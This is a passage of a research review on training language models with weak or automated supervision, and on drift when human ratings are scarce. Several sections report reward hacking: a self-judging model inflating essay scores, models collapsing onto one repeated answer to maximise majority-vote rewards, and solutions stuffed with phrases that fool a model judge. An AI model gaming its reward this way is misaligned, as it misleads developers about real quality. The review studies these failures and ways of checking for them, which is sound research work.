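Training on mistaken labels doesn't always teach a model the mistakes. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with small models in place of human raters. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

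share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, the median share recovered was about 25% at the largest size gap between teacher and student. On the preference pairs used for ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to the one discussed here, the share was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

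The students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap was large, accuracy on the preference pairs often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but a developer needs correct labels to find that point.

To let the student keep its own view when it was confident, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

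loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher's label + α × mismatch with the student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The formula amounts to training on one soft label that mixes the two judgments. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 20%, the student's verdict is yes, and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%. At that value of α, which the researchers used for their largest students, the target always falls on the same side of 50% as the student's verdict. The teacher has the most influence early on, because α starts at 0 and reaches its full value a fifth of the way through training.

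On the language tasks with the widest gap between teacher and student, the added term raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. It made smaller students slightly worse. The term gradually lets the model keep its own label when it disagrees with the teacher, and it probably worked because the large model already knew more about these tasks than its teacher did. No method in the paper worked in every setting, and students still performed far below their ceiling on preference pairs.

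A model trained on human labels may be less likely to surpass its supervisors than one trained on a smaller model's labels. The large models had trouble reproducing a smaller model's errors, but a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be good at predicting human errors. It could then learn to give the answer a rater would give, even when it has a better one.

The researchers also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, apparently because losing data then hurt as much as removing errors helped.

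### Which mistakes a student copies

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain why a student model corrects some of its teacher's mistakes and copies others. In one example, the teacher labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match every label by looking for those two words, so it repeats all the teacher's mistakes and can only guess about the other texts. A student that starts from a language model's representation of whole sentences does better than the teacher on the labelled texts and reasonably well on the rest.

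Their theorems apply to students that usually give similar items the same label. If most items similar to a mislabelled one have correct labels, a student that matches the wrong label will also get some of the similar items wrong, so training favours the correct answer.

By this reasoning, a strong model should recover well from a tired rater's scattered mistakes but badly from a rater's habit of always picking the longer answer, because that rule is easy to learn and similar pairs contain the same error. The theory also suggests that dropping a few contested pairs does little harm if similar pairs remain, but more if it removes a whole topic from the data.

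### When disagreement measures improvement

A student that corrects its teacher has to disagree with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the amount of disagreement sets a minimum for the improvement. They considered numerical scores and measured every difference as an average squared difference:

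student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.50 and the trained student's scores differ from the teacher's by 0.20, the student's error is at most 0.30.

For the proof, imagine every possible way of scoring as a point in space. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher, among all the points the student can reach. Expanding the square gives:

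teacher's error = student's error + disagreement + 2 × average of [(truth − student) × (student − teacher)]

Suppose the student could also reach the truth and every point on the straight line to it. Then the last term can't be negative, because if it were, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, and training has already brought it as close as possible. The teacher's error is therefore at least the sum of the student's error and the disagreement.

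The proof requires the loss to be squared error, so the theorem does not cover choices between two answers. Any blend of two scoring functions available to the student must also be available, which is true when a developer trains only the last linear layer of a network. The correct scoring function must be among those available, and training must find the exact best fit to the teacher. A second theorem relaxes the last two requirements by adding error terms.

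Those terms can matter in practice. When Charikar and colleagues predicted properties of molecules, the students' gains followed the disagreement closely. On one dataset, however, the exact bound would have limited the errors of eight students to values between 0.90 and 1.20, but each student's actual error was 0.04 to 0.17 above its bound. The formula still identified the best of the eight.

When the assumptions fail, the size of a disagreement doesn't show which side is right. If a rater gives an answer 4 points and the model gives it 6, the squared difference is 4 whether the correct score is 4 or 6. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles so that a less capable student learned from a better teacher. The disagreement then matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger model learned a poorer representation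 than the smaller one. A developer therefore can't assume that the larger model is the stronger one.

If a student disagrees with the raters on 20% of preference pairs, its accuracy could be anywhere from 20 points below theirs to 20 points above. If it is right on 65% of the contested pairs, it is 0.20 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 6 points more accurate than the raters. Estimating that 65% requires reference answers for a sample of the contested pairs.

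### Predicting which labels to trust

More recent work tries to filter out wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher model's answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activations as it finishes the answer. They trained the network on a dataset with known answers, then used it to score the teacher's labels on new data. The student trained only on the highest-scoring labels.

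The researchers compared this with training on an equal number of random labels from the same teacher, and on an equal number of correct labels. These are the results for some of the larger students:

| Task | Teacher and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Random labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
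| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 43.1% | OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B, 4.3% | Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 28.5% | OLMo2 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On general knowledge, the filtered labels were about as useful as correct ones. In maths, random labels from a very weak teacher already produced most of the gain, so the filter could add little. In chess, the OLMo2 student did much worse with filtered labels than with correct ones.

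The Qwen3 chess student did better with filtered labels than with the official solutions, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. Restoring the official moves for those puzzles changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the student still scored 43.6%. A chess engine also rated many of the teacher's "wrong" moves as stronger than the official ones. Reference answers can be wrong, so a developer shouldn't assume that every label that contradicts one is an error.

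The method also offers a way to decide how many labels to drop. The developer checks a small sample and calculates an upper limit on the error rate among labels above a given trust score:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of checked labels above that score, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. With 300 such labels and a δ of 5%, the square root adds about 7 percentage points, so no more than about 3% of the checked labels can be wrong if the limit is to stay below 10%. In the researchers' example, a limit of 10% meant keeping only 16% of the labels. Trying many thresholds and choosing the most convenient one weakens the guarantee unless the developer corrects for it.

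The filter needs the judge's activations, so it can't assess human ratings. A developer could use it on the model judge, keeping the labels that pass and sending the rest to people. The developer would first need questions in the same format with known answers, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter became less reliable when the format changed. The need for known answers makes the filter hard to use on questions of taste.

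### Labels made without people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left human labels out altogether. The researchers, from Anthropic and other organisations, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, meaning one that has had no training on human feedback. Each candidate set receives a score:

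score = α × [sum of ln(probability of each label, given all the others)] − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Labels contradict each other when, for instance, they rank A above B in one place and B above A in another. Without a check for contradictions, the search can give every item the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. On chatbot preference pairs, this almost always happened when the researchers removed the check.

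The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but is less likely to do so when the fall is larger or the search is further along. The search can also return to items it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

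Llama models trained on these labels recognised correct maths solutions 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On chatbot preference pairs, models trained on the self-made labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowd labels.

In that last result, each crowd label was one person's choice, and the reference was the majority choice of four people. The self-made labels were a better guide to what most people would choose than one person's choice was, but this doesn't show that the model knew better than people what makes a good answer. The result supports letting a model overrule a single rater who stands in for the public, but gives little evidence about whether it should overrule a panel.

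The method also can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The labels from the search were no more accurate than guessing. A human rater and the model may disagree on an item because of such a preference, and then only the person who holds it can supply the label.

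In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. The human supervision is already in the pretrained model, which learned it from human text. In their account, a developer with N correct labels should look for the set of answers that maximises:

accuracy on the N labels − √((c − 2 log₂ P) / 2N)

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set of answers, and c is a constant. The penalty is large when P is small, but quadrupling the number of correct labels halves it. A developer with few reliable human labels should therefore rely more on the model, and shift towards the labels as their number grows. The theory also predicts failure when the pretrained model is a poor guide to the correct answers, as it was for the poems. Internal Coherence Maximization optimises a closely related score, so the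 theory applies to it only approximately.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a reward model on self-made labels for 5,000 preference pairs, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison doesn't show which assistant people would have preferred.

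### Sending suspect labels to people

A developer who wants human labels but can afford only a few has to choose which items to send. At Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, made this choice with a reward model. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then calculate a reward gap for each pair:

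gap = score of the answer labelled better − score of the answer labelled worse

A large positive gap means the label is consistent with the other labels. A negative gap means the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on, often because similar pairs have the opposite label.

The researchers sort the pairs by gap and find the point where the gaps start to rise steeply. If that point is +2, they accept the labels with gaps above +2, flip those below −2 without review, and ask people to label pairs starting from −2. The next reward model trains on the improved labels, and the cycle repeats. Each human label appears four times in the training data to give it more weight. The researchers also leave out many of the doubtful model labels, especially in the early rounds.

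The researchers tested the method on chatbot conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. When the process started from GPT-4o's labels, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the conversations, with human labels for 6% of the pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries, with human labels for 7%. The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets, but the researchers ran the process on a random quarter of each, so humans labeled roughly one in four of the pairs used.

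A second test, which started from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini, shows how much the weighting and dropping mattered:

| After five rounds | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

At ordinary weight, the human labels were apparently too few to outweigh the wrong labels around them. But increasing their weight by repeating each one eight times worked less well than repeating it four times.

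All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels. The researchers collected no new ratings for the experiment and looked up a label in the existing dataset whenever the method needed one. Even a perfect score would show only that the method had reproduced those labels, not that the people were right.

The researchers had also edited their reference labels. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped the ones it contradicted, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. The edited labels are easier for a reward model to predict, which probably favours a method built on reward models. If most raters were biased towards long answers, the editing could also have reversed the choices of the few who weren't.

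Some evidence suggests that the flips did more good than harm. On the conversations, a model trained on the edited labels won 55.7% of comparisons with a baseline model, while one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. A model trained on data from the full method won 58.1%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all these comparisons, so the evidence for letting a model overrule people depends on another model's judgment.

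### Training a model to judge objections

When a reference answer exists, a developer can train the model to handle the conflict itself. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) describes having a model answer a question, argue against its answer, judge whether the objection was right, and then answer again. The reward depends on whether the first answer, the judgment and the final answer are correct. The penalty is the same for giving up a correct answer as for rejecting a correct objection, because penalising only one of these errors could teach the model to resist every objection or accept every one.

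The models needed the training because they often abandoned correct answers when challenged. When they were right and a challenger was wrong, Qwen3 8B ended on the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 2 9B only 25.1%. When they were wrong and the challenger was right, the rates were 84.1% and 93.2%. A model judge that yields this easily would adopt a rater's mistakes almost as readily as their corrections.

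Ordinary training for accuracy improved the models' first answers but barely changed how they responded to objections. With the new training, Qwen3 gave up correct answers 25 percentage points less often than after ordinary training, and Gemma 36 points less often. The improvement carried over to challengers not used in training, including stronger ones. The new training requires answers that a program can check against a reference, so it can't teach a model when to accept an objection about taste.

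## What happens when human ratings become rare

People can rate only a small share of what a busy system produces, so the model's scores come to determine most of its training data. If the model judge scores one style slightly higher, it will do so in every round, and each new model will train on the outputs the judge selected. The likely result is drift, a growing gap between what the system rewards and what careful human raters would choose.

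### How selection compounds a small preference

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out how fast repeated selection changes a model. In their set-up, the model produces several candidates, a judge picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The image generator Midjourney works in a similar way, offering users four pictures and letting them enlarge one. The judge chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(reward), so higher rewards are favoured but don't always win. When there are very many candidates:

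new probability of an output = old probability × e^(its reward) / average of e^(reward)

Suppose a model writes half its answers in a warm style and half in a plain one, and the model judge scores warm answers 0.5 higher. This preference is mild, as the judge would pick the warm answer in 62% of direct comparisons. But each round of selection multiplies the odds of a warm answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After five rounds the odds are 12 to 1, and warm answers make up 92% of outputs. With only four candidates per prompt, they make up 87%, because selecting from K candidates can make an output at most K times as likely in one round.

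Ferbach and colleagues showed that, with many candidates, t rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the starting model. A developer who keeps the loop running therefore weakens that penalty, perhaps without noticing.

They also proved that selection removes variety. The average of e^(reward) rises fastest when the candidates differ most, then levels off as the low-scoring ones disappear. By round 20 of the example, only about one output in 22,000 would be plain. If the developer then hired people to choose between four candidates, those people would almost never see a plain one.

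This can happen even when the judge has no explicit preference. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on the pictures a classifier could identify most confidently. The reward favoured no particular subject, but some subjects were easier for the classifier to identify, and the mix of subjects became increasingly uneven.

### How much weight people need

Now suppose people prefer the plain style by 1.0, twice as strongly as the model judge prefers the warm one. If the developer averages the two scores and gives the human score a weight of w, the warm style's lead is:

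0.5 × (1 − w) − 1.0 × w = 0.5 − 1.5w

The lead disappears when w is one third. Below that, people slow the drift without reversing it:

| Weight of human score | Lead of warm style | Warm answers after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 85% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 33% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.25 | 22% |

Averaging requires a human score for every candidate, or a reward model that predicts one. When ratings are scarce, a developer may instead let people choose some of the outputs to keep and let the model choose the rest. Wei and Zhang (2025) analysed this kind of mixture in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. They were concerned with a company that pays users to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, but the same mathematics applies when a model judge makes the second group of choices.

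Splitting the choices can preserve both styles because a style grows fastest under its supporters' choices when it is rare. If people choose a quarter of the kept outputs in the example and the model chooses the rest, their formula implies that warm answers settle at about 80%. Averaging the scores with the same 25% human weight would eventually make every answer warm. With splitting, both styles survive only if people make between about 19% and 51% of the choices. Below that range the plain style dies out, and above it the warm one does.

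More generally, Wei and Zhang found that the outcome depends on the correlation between the two groups' preferences. If outputs that please one group also tend to please the other, the model keeps improving by the users' standard. If the other group's choices are unrelated to what users want, they only slow the improvement. If the preferences conflict, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and quality as users see it may rise and fall. A model judge whose ratings match people's on most subjects could therefore still cause drift on the few where they conflict.

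### Adding human-made data

Another way to limit drift is to include human-made data in every round of training. Suppose half of this data is warm and half is plain. In the example, the share of warm answers then settles at about 61% if human-made data makes up half of each round's training data, and at about 88% if it makes up only a tenth.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a general limit on how far a model can move from its original data under this mixture. The limit applies only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, or a quarter with four candidates. Their image experiment was well outside that condition, because curated pictures were a third of the training data and selection kept only one picture in 20. The mix of subjects still stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

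Old human answers can't replace current ratings, because human-made data pulls a model towards whatever the data contains, which may differ from what people now prefer. In the example, it pulls the model towards an even mix, although people prefer plain answers. Wei and Zhang found that adding real data does not reliably protect a model when the choices conflict with users' preferences.

### Essays that improved only on paper

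Drift can also happen without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 human-written college application essays over five rounds. The same model acted as judge, scoring each essay out of 10 and suggesting changes, and as author, rewriting it. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

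When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, its scores as judge for the original essays were similar to the human raters' scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. The judge and the raters agreed most about grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores soon levelled off or fell.

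When GPT-3.5 scored each essay in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap was not simply due to a model grading the essays. The researchers also varied how much of the history the two roles could see. The gap was clear when both saw one earlier round and larger when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant, though with so few essays a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

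Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads the author and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way. An agent that grades its latest attempt while reading its earlier attempts and grades shares context in a similar way. Grading in a fresh conversation is a simple precaution, though any self-preference that doesn't depend on the history would remain.

GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human scores of its later drafts rose. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. The study is still useful because it measured drift with human scores on a task with no correct answer.

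### Rewarding the majority answer

Most recent experiments on training without human labels use math problems, where researchers can compare the model's rewards with correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model attempted each problem 32 times, and the most common final answer served as the label. Attempts that gave this answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. If 20 of the 32 attempts end in the answer 12, the model learns to give that answer more often.

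This worked well at first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best score was about as good as when it trained on correct labels. With DAPO, the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

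A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to everything, without solving any problems. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a developer could save the best version by regularly testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers.

A model judge can fail in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school mathematics problems and then answer "Is the answer correct?" about its own solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on true answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

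Adding three judges from other model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model found wording that most of the judges accepted.

Early success also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority-vote rewards on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and problems about graphs (networks of connected points). Only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved, though a general Qwen model made temporary gains in science but collapsed after about 500 steps. Rewarding models for confidence in their own answers led to collapse in every setting.

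The same models often tolerated wrong labels that stayed fixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong. Fixed labels may be safer than majority votes because a model can't change them to raise its reward.

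### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

Collapse can depend on the size of the training set. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from an earlier finding that majority-vote training stayed stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In Ding's explanation, training makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem, but each of N problems receives only 1/N of the training. Every problem also contributes to tendencies that affect all the answers, such as a habit of answering with small numbers. With more problems, the model stays undecided for longer, which gives a shared tendency more time to grow.

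Ding's simplified model has two possible answers per problem and three attempts. It predicts collapse above roughly this number of problems:

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each answer, and G is larger when the model is less certain. If the model initially gives its favoured answer 55% of the time, G is 1.36. At 70%, G is 0.14, so the model can handle about ten times as many problems. Above 79%, small shared tendencies shrink, whatever the number of problems.

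Experiments with a small network supported the mechanism, since removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But Ding could not reliably predict from measurements at the start which runs would collapse, because the network's internal connections between problems changed during training. A bonus for varied answers prevented the model from settling on one answer, but the instability moved elsewhere and accuracy still suffered.

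### Why self-rewarding can work

Self-rewarding also has theoretical support. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. In the selection formula, this reward squares the odds in every round. An answer that starts at 60% against a single alternative rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

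Fu and colleagues proved that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. They measure how poor the starting model is by the average of 1/(probability of its most likely answer). If that probability is 1% on every prompt, the measure is 100, and a single round may need a very large sample to work. Over several rounds, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially, while the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The proof assumes that the probability of the model's top answer always stays above some minimum and clearly exceeds that of the next answer.

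In this theory, a model succeeds when it concentrates on the answer it already considers most likely. This improves accuracy when the most likely answer is usually right, as it often is in mathematics. But the odds of that answer grow just as fast when it is wrong or people dislike it. Fu and colleagues therefore explain how a model becomes consistent with itself, which doesn't guarantee that it agrees with people.

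### When wrong votes cancel out

The strongest evidence in favour of majority voting comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026). The paper examines how a model can learn from a vote that is often wrong. Each training step combines the changes suggested by many problems, 256 in the main experiment. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so the rest of the batch can outweigh a wrong label.

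Wrong labels matter more when they push the model in the same direction. Thirty equally strong errors that push the same way have 30 times the effect of one, but if their directions are unrelated, the combined effect is only about √30 ≈ 5.5 times as large. Correct labels share a direction, so with enough problems they outweigh errors that push in unrelated directions.

Wilson and colleagues measured this by calculating the training steps that different rewards would produce from the same responses. In this table, 1 means that a reward changes the model in the same direction as correct labels, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means a partly opposite one:

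| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Match with direction of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| An existing reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | – | −0.42 |

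The 1.01 is above 1 only because of sampling error. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random left the direction intact, but reversing the same number among the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones nearly destroyed it. The reward model did well, but its match was reliably below 1, so it pushed slightly in the wrong direction.

Majority-vote training corrected some of the model's errors, but training with correct labels helped more. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. On the full test, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

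These results do not rule out a later collapse, because the training runs lasted only about 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw the decline begin after several hundred. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from different steps had a small shared component and accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. That component could matter much more in a long run, especially if the system becomes more consistent by repeating the same mistakes.

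### How much outside checking is enough

A small amount of reliable information can prevent collapse in some systems. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their experiment but showed the model judge the true answer on some problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training when the judge saw true answers on 10% of problems, and fell only slightly when it saw them on 1%.

The form of the reward may help explain why 1% was nearly enough. Phrases that persuade a judge on one problem tend to work on others, so a few problems can teach the model that these phrases don't help when the judge has the answer. The logarithm also penalizes a confident rejection heavily. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by about 0.1, but if it falls from 90% to 0.1%, the reward falls by 6.8. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation.

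*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 models trained on competition mathematics improved and then collapsed, even with correct labels for a random 20% of problems. Majority votes supplied the labels for the rest. When the researchers used only majority votes, the votes became less accurate before the models' performance fell sharply. Training was stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong votes, so those votes were probably the main cause of the collapse.

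The value of a correct label depends on how much it changes the training signal. Say a model attempts a problem eight times and five attempts agree:

- If the five are right, a correct label changes nothing.
- If all eight are wrong, a correct label removes a misleading reward. On Wang and colleagues' measure, the change is about 2.8.
- If the five are wrong and the other three are right, a correct label reverses the reward for every attempt, and the change is about 5.7.

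The best problems to label are therefore those where the majority is wrong but a sizeable minority is right. Finding them perfectly would require knowing all the answers in advance. Wang and colleagues tested this ideal and a practical substitute called CARE, which predicts from the attempts whether the majority is right and how much a correct label would change. CARE keeps the most reliable majority votes, obtains correct labels for the 20% of problems where they should help most, and discards the rest. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

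| Training labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct, ideal choice | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Ideal targeting largely prevented collapse and improved the two larger models, but it did no better than random choice on the smallest. CARE did better than ideal targeting because it also discarded doubtful majority votes. Models trained only on the correct labels, even randomly chosen ones, did better than models that also used majority votes for the rest of the data. A developer with few good labels may therefore get a better model by discarding much of the automatically labeled data.

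Rentschler and Roberts probably needed so few answers because their problems were easier and their model's tricks worked across many of them, so a few checks could expose the tricks. In the other study, the wrong votes on competition problems were mostly specific to each problem, so a correct label for one could do little to correct the next.

Some systems need far more checking. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one controlled experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers with a feature that the model could learn to produce. Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step helped in milder cases, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature.

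Outside checks can be useful even when they are imperfect. In another study from the review, a software tool checked the model's attempts, and only 25% to 39% of those it approved were correct. Giving approved attempts extra weight in the majority vote still beat ordinary voting on all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the attempts it rejected made the results worse.

### From mathematics to human taste

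Apart from the essay study, nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. The models are also very similar. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 used one from the Qwen family. The selection formula applies to any reward, including one based on taste, but the reassuring results depend partly on features of mathematics that preference labels lack.

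Wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ from one another, so most rewards can be correct even when the majority label is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Suppose 32 attempts are all wrong and the most common answer appears four times. Those four attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other 28 correctly receive nothing, so 28 of the 32 rewards are right.

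A choice between two answers offers no such protection. If the label names the wrong answer, only a judge who chose that answer gets the reward, so every reward for that pair is wrong. Errors about taste are also more likely to favor the same kinds of answers. A preference for long, confident or flattering answers applies to thousands of prompts, and Wilson and colleagues found that rewarding length alone moved a model partly away from correct answers.

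Some experiments have trained models on tasks that are harder to check, using a model judge to score answers against a set of criteria. In a medical study from Gupta and Joshi's review, a weak judge credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on, but the share of those new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge did not show this trend, yet other judges who did not use the criteria still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge apparently applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria were incomplete.

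A better judge may even hide the problem. In a study of creative writing, also from the review, training against a judge that reasoned before scoring produced answers that fooled the more capable judge the researchers used as their reference. The trained model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. The training and reference scores both came from models, so a developer would need human ratings to find out whether the writing had improved.

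It is unclear how many human ratings would keep a system aligned with people's taste. The 1% and 20% figures are for correct answers, and human ratings are less reliable. Choosing which items people should rate is also harder, since no answer key shows where the model judge is wrong.

A developer could adapt the targeting idea to look for biases instead of individual errors. If the system's answers are getting longer, for example, people could rate pairs of similar quality that differ mainly in length. A consistent difference between their choices and the model's would justify correcting the reward for all such pairs. A few hundred ratings spread across unrelated items might not justify that correction. No experiment here tested this approach, and it can find only the biases that someone thinks to look for, so the developer also needs human ratings of randomly chosen outputs to notice the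 others.

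## Auditing the loop with few human ratings

A developer who can afford 50 human ratings a week can use them to measure a self-curating system or to repair it, but each use needs different items. For measurement, people rate an audit sample, a random selection of outputs that the developer keeps out of training. For repair, they rate the items the system will learn most from, such as mathematics problems whose majority answer was probably wrong.

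### Separate ratings for measurement and repair

Pooling ratings of randomly chosen outputs with ratings of outputs the model judge is unsure about gives an agreement rate that depends on the mix. Suppose the judge is unsure about a tenth of all outputs. It agrees with raters on 50% of those and 90% of the rest, so its overall agreement is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%. In the first month, the developer collects 200 ratings of each kind, and the pooled agreement is 68%. In the second month, the developer collects 300 random ratings and 100 from the unsure group, and the pooled agreement is 77%. The 9-point rise comes entirely from the change in mix, because the judge is the same in both months.

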